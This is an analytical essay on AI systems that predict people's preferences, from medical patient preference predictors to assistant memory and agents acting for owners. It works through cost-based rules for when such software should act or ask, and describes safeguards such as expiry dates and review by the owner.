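Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that personalized predictors are unnecessary when a patient's records contain a clear statement about treatment, because the family can read it without a model. The paper argues that they are unhelpful when there is no such statement, because the model fills the gap with patterns from the general population, in wording that sounds like the patient's. Marchegiani instead proposes software that finds the patient's own statements and shows them word for word, with their date, source and context.

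The argument does not cover records with many weak clues and no clear statement. In the digital-twin data, an ordinary regression predicted some of the differences between people from their answers to other questions. A predictor could therefore improve accuracy even without a direct statement from the patient, although this would not satisfy critics who want the decision to rest on the patient's own reasons. Showing dated statements also lets a family see whether the patient refused ventilation once, after a frightening hospital visit, or repeatedly over ten years.

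In the first tests, predictors did about as well as surrogates. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke et al., 2025) used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of health and ageing to predict whether they would want resuscitation. The models predicted correctly up to 70.6% of the time and outperformed participants' partners. The study covered only one question about one treatment, so it does not show how well the models would predict a series of different decisions.

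In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues generated 50 synthetic patients from the choices of real people with a history of cancer, then gave GPT-4 answers from these patients. GPT-4 predicted about 70% of new choices correctly and did better when the options differed more clearly. In an experiment that varied the number of example answers, accuracy rose from 53% with five examples to 64% with ten, then levelled off. Random variation in the choices could have caused this plateau, but so could GPT-4's limitations.

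*Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* (Belanger, 2025) reports that no hospital had used an AI surrogate by October 2025. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (2022), 21 of 26 experienced human surrogates supported the idea of a tool that predicts patients' preferences, but surrogates wanted to decide how to use it.

### What AI assistants store about their users

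AI assistants already keep notes about users' preferences from earlier conversations. *Agentic Memory* (2026) gives an example in which a user changes their preferred study session from 60 minutes to 120. The assistant first records the new preference together with the old one. When the user later confirms that 120 minutes works well, the assistant keeps only the new value.

Replacing an old preference with the new one keeps the memory tidy but removes the evidence needed to tell a lasting change from a temporary one. If the user asks for 60 minutes again next month, the assistant can't see that they are returning to an earlier preference. A dated history would show this and let the assistant estimate how often the user's preference changes.

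Some newer designs keep more of the history. *TransMem* (2026) describes memories that contain a mix of outdated preferences, passing states and current intentions. It stores each change as a separate record of how one preference replaced another. *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2025) criticises existing systems for assuming that preferences are stable. It combines an average of recent behaviour with a longer-running average in which older behaviour gradually loses weight.

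The two averages correspond roughly to a value state and a value trait, so the right mixture of them depends on the task. Someone who has eaten lightly all week because of a stomach illness may want the assistant to follow the recent average when it orders dinner tonight, but not when it chooses a restaurant for their birthday in three months.

Tests of an assistant's memory seldom show whether it would choose what its user would choose on another day. *AlpsBench* (2026), for example, has assistants keep, add or modify stored preferences after new conversations, then compares the results with records made by human annotators. An assistant can pass by correctly recording that a user wants window seats, even if the user would ask for an aisle seat on half of their flights. A better test would ask the user to choose again a few weeks later.

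### How well agents represent their owners

A small study of household energy comes closer to such a test. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) used a survey that included Schwartz's 21 value items to build agents for 12 people in the United Kingdom. In an interview, participants corrected the description of themselves and compared the agent's answers with their own. Where the answers differed substantially, Fell updated the description and tried again. Participants and their agents later answered the same questions about five new scenarios separately.

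Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, but agreement between agents and participants on the new scenarios was mixed. Participants sometimes chose neither side, whereas the agents always took one and were more likely to express strong views. One scenario proposed slowing the charging of electric cars when little renewable power was available, a topic the interviews had not covered. Whenever an agent and its participant took opposite sides on it, the agent was in favour and the participant against. Participants worried about needing the car urgently, while the agents focused on the benefits to the electricity grid.

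An agent can follow its description correctly and still not match the participant. One participant opposed a cheaper energy tariff for poorer households in the interview, and Fell added this to the agent's description. In the later survey, the agent opposed a similar tariff, but the participant was neutral. Fell therefore warns against treating the later survey answers as the truth. With 12 participants, the study can show what kinds of error occur but not how common they are.

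An owner may not want an agent to act even when it shares their values. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) used 121 people's answers to the 21-item Portrait Values Questionnaire to build three AI advisers for each person. In eight everyday dilemmas, the first adviser recommended the option that matched the person's higher-scoring value and argued from that value. The second recommended the same option for the opposite reason. The third argued from the person's higher-scoring value but recommended the other option.

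People most often said they would ask the third adviser (40% of choices). People seeking advice may like to hear their own values used to challenge their first inclination. The questionnaire may also have put some people's values in the wrong order, since the 21-item version had an average alpha of only 0.57. For hypothetical new tasks, participants rejected all three advisers 12% of the time when choosing whom to consult and 38% of the time when choosing who would act on their behalf.

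People may be reluctant to let an AI act for them even when it gets better results. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), participants in a negotiation could use an AI as an adviser, a coach or a delegate that acted for them. The delegate produced the greatest benefit overall, but 107 people said they would choose the adviser next time, and only 47 said they would choose the delegate.

### Whether a profile is a sound basis for acting

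A profile has to be compared with whatever would otherwise guide the decision. Relatives misjudge what a person would want about a third of the time, and the person's own answer on a bad day may not reflect their usual priorities. A profile averages many answers, ideally from several days, so it can be steadier than any one of them.

That advantage comes from averaging, so asking a broad question is not enough to provide it. Murali and colleagues found that patients' general goals, such as living longer or being comfortable, were no more stable than their preferences about particular treatments. A person's mood that day affects a single answer about a goal just as much as a single answer about a ventilator. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* (2025) found only four studies of general goals, so the evidence is limited.

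The main weakness of a profile is that it is least dependable where people most need help deciding. In the kidney studies, people changed their answers mostly on contested pairs. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* (2020), which followed frail older people for 24 weeks, reports a similar pattern. Participants disagreed about the importance of extending life, and only 61% rated it consistently. For five other priorities, including comfort and independence, at least 80% gave stable ratings. Most people considered those five important throughout, which leaves less room for answers to change.

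A profile can also mislead when software uses it outside the setting in which the person answered. Fell's agents had to apply general descriptions to car charging, and a profile of someone's priorities at work may be wrong about their family. A relative who misjudges a patient affects only that patient, but a model that errs towards the same side for thousands of owners could shift the demand on an electricity grid or the outcome of a consultation. Each owner sees only their own agent, so none of them would notice the pattern.

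### When to act and when to ask

If software can reach its owner, it should act without asking only when

chance of a wrong choice × cost of a wrong choice < cost of asking.

Suppose a mistake is 20 times as bad as asking the person a question. The software should then act only if the chance of a mistake is below 1/20, or 5%. At a response stability of 99%, roughly the figure for easy kidney pairs, the expected harm of acting is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 times that of asking, so the software should act. At 86%, the figure for contested pairs, it is 0.14 × 20 = 2.8 times that of asking, so the software should ask.

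| Cost of a mistake, in questions | Response stability needed to act | At 86% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | Act | Act |
| 5 | 80% | Act | Act |
| 20 | 95% | Ask | Act |
| 200 | 99.5% | Ask | Ask |

The cost of a mistake should include harm to other people, such as a kidney patient who loses years of life.

Asking the owner also delays the action, and *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) adds this delay to the burden of answering. If the owner has a one-in-four chance of replying in any hour, the expected wait is four hours. If each hour of delay is half as bad as answering one question, asking is as bad as answering 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 questions. The software should then act even if its prediction is only 86% likely to be right, because the expected harm from a mistake is 2.8, which is less than 3. A patient in a coma will not reply however long the doctors wait, so a prediction too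 uncertain for an ordinary assistant to act on may still be worth using in medicine.

In *AcCoRD* (2026), one type of agent must ask whenever it is uncertain about any preference relevant to its next step, without weighing the drawbacks of asking. Almost every preference is a little uncertain, so an agent that followed this rule literally would ask about trivial choices. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) instead lets software stay silent, ask, offer help or act, and weighs the benefits against the harm from interruptions, questions, mistakes and lost privacy. It rules out external actions when the software does not know whether it has permission, and a confident prediction of someone's values does not count as permission.

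The 86% in the calculation is the chance of matching what the person would choose today. That is the right standard for ordering their dinner, and asking them today removes the uncertainty. But if the aim is to follow the person's usual priorities, and the software already knows their usual answer, asking once is less reliable than using that answer, because the person will give a different one 14% of the time. For a decision such as a pension, the software should ask on several days or show the person their earlier answers.

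Software also has to estimate from limited evidence how consistently a person answers a question. If every level of consistency is equally likely beforehand, someone who has given the same answer *n* times in a row has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of giving a different one next time. After six identical answers, the chance is 12.5%. If a mistake is as bad as asking 20 questions, the chance has to be below 5% for acting without asking to be better, which takes 19 identical answers. Fewer would be enough if the software knew that nearly everyone answers this question consistently.

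The calculation changes again if software will repeat a choice many times. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a stored preference is wrong, and the software will use it 50 times before anyone notices. If each mistake is as bad as asking 20 questions, the expected harm is 0.01 × 20 × 50 = 10 questions, so the software should ask once before it starts, because one answer could prevent all 50 mistakes. If the 1% instead comes from independent day-to-day variation, one answer can prevent only that day's mistake.

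### Safeguards

Software should store how uncertain each score is and why. *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* (2026) gives the example of a home assistant that adjusts the lights automatically in a familiar situation but only suggests the change in a new one, even if its prediction has the same confidence level in both. The standard error should include variation between occasions, or the software will sometimes act without asking the user when it should ask first.

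Setting an expiry date for each kind of choice is more useful than setting one for a whole profile. The table shows when the chance that two values are in the wrong order would reach 5%. It uses the invented scale, with ten questions on each of four days, a flat prior, and drift that matches Conley's annual stability of 0.98.

| Measured gap between two values | Time until the chance of a wrong order reaches 5% |
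|---|---|
| 0.8 points | Under 3 months |
| 1.0 points | 2.6 years |
| 1.2 points | 5.8 years |
| 1.5 points | 12 years |

These times do not allow for major events such as a serious diagnosis, after which the software should ask again whatever the date.

Separate profiles for work, family and health avoid applying priorities from one setting to another, but leave fewer answers for each profile. On the same scale, dividing the four sessions equally between two roles gives a standard error of 0.47 points for each role. Combining the sessions lowers the standard error to 0.34 points but adds an error of half the difference between the roles. Separate profiles are therefore more accurate when a person's level differs by more than about 0.7 points between roles. The woman who rated security at 5.5 as a parent and 4.0 as an employee would need separate profiles, because her ratings differ by 1.5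 points.

Mistakes do less harm when actions are reversible. If undoing a choice is as much trouble as answering two questions instead of 20, the software can act at a response stability of 86%, provided that the owner notices the mistake. If owners notice only half of the mistakes, the expected burden of acting is 0.14 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 20) ≈ 1.5 questions. That is more than the burden of answering one question, so the software should ask. Acting is worthwhile only if owners notice at least about 71% of the mistakes.

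Seeing what an agent does can also prompt people to state preferences they had not thought to mention. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), participants often did not specify details such as a brand of toothpaste until they saw the agent going against their preference. A draft order or message lets people state such preferences before any money is spent.

Review by the owner is the weakest safeguard if the owner only approves a description. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a system that puts its main inferences about a person into plain language and lets the person confirm or remove each one. This can catch obvious errors, but people readily accept flattering or general descriptions, and many participants in Hall's experiment defended moral views they had not expressed. In a stricter review, the owner would answer new questions on a different day from the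 original questionnaire, before seeing the software's predictions. Fell's participants answered such questions, but they never saw how often their agents had disagreed with them.
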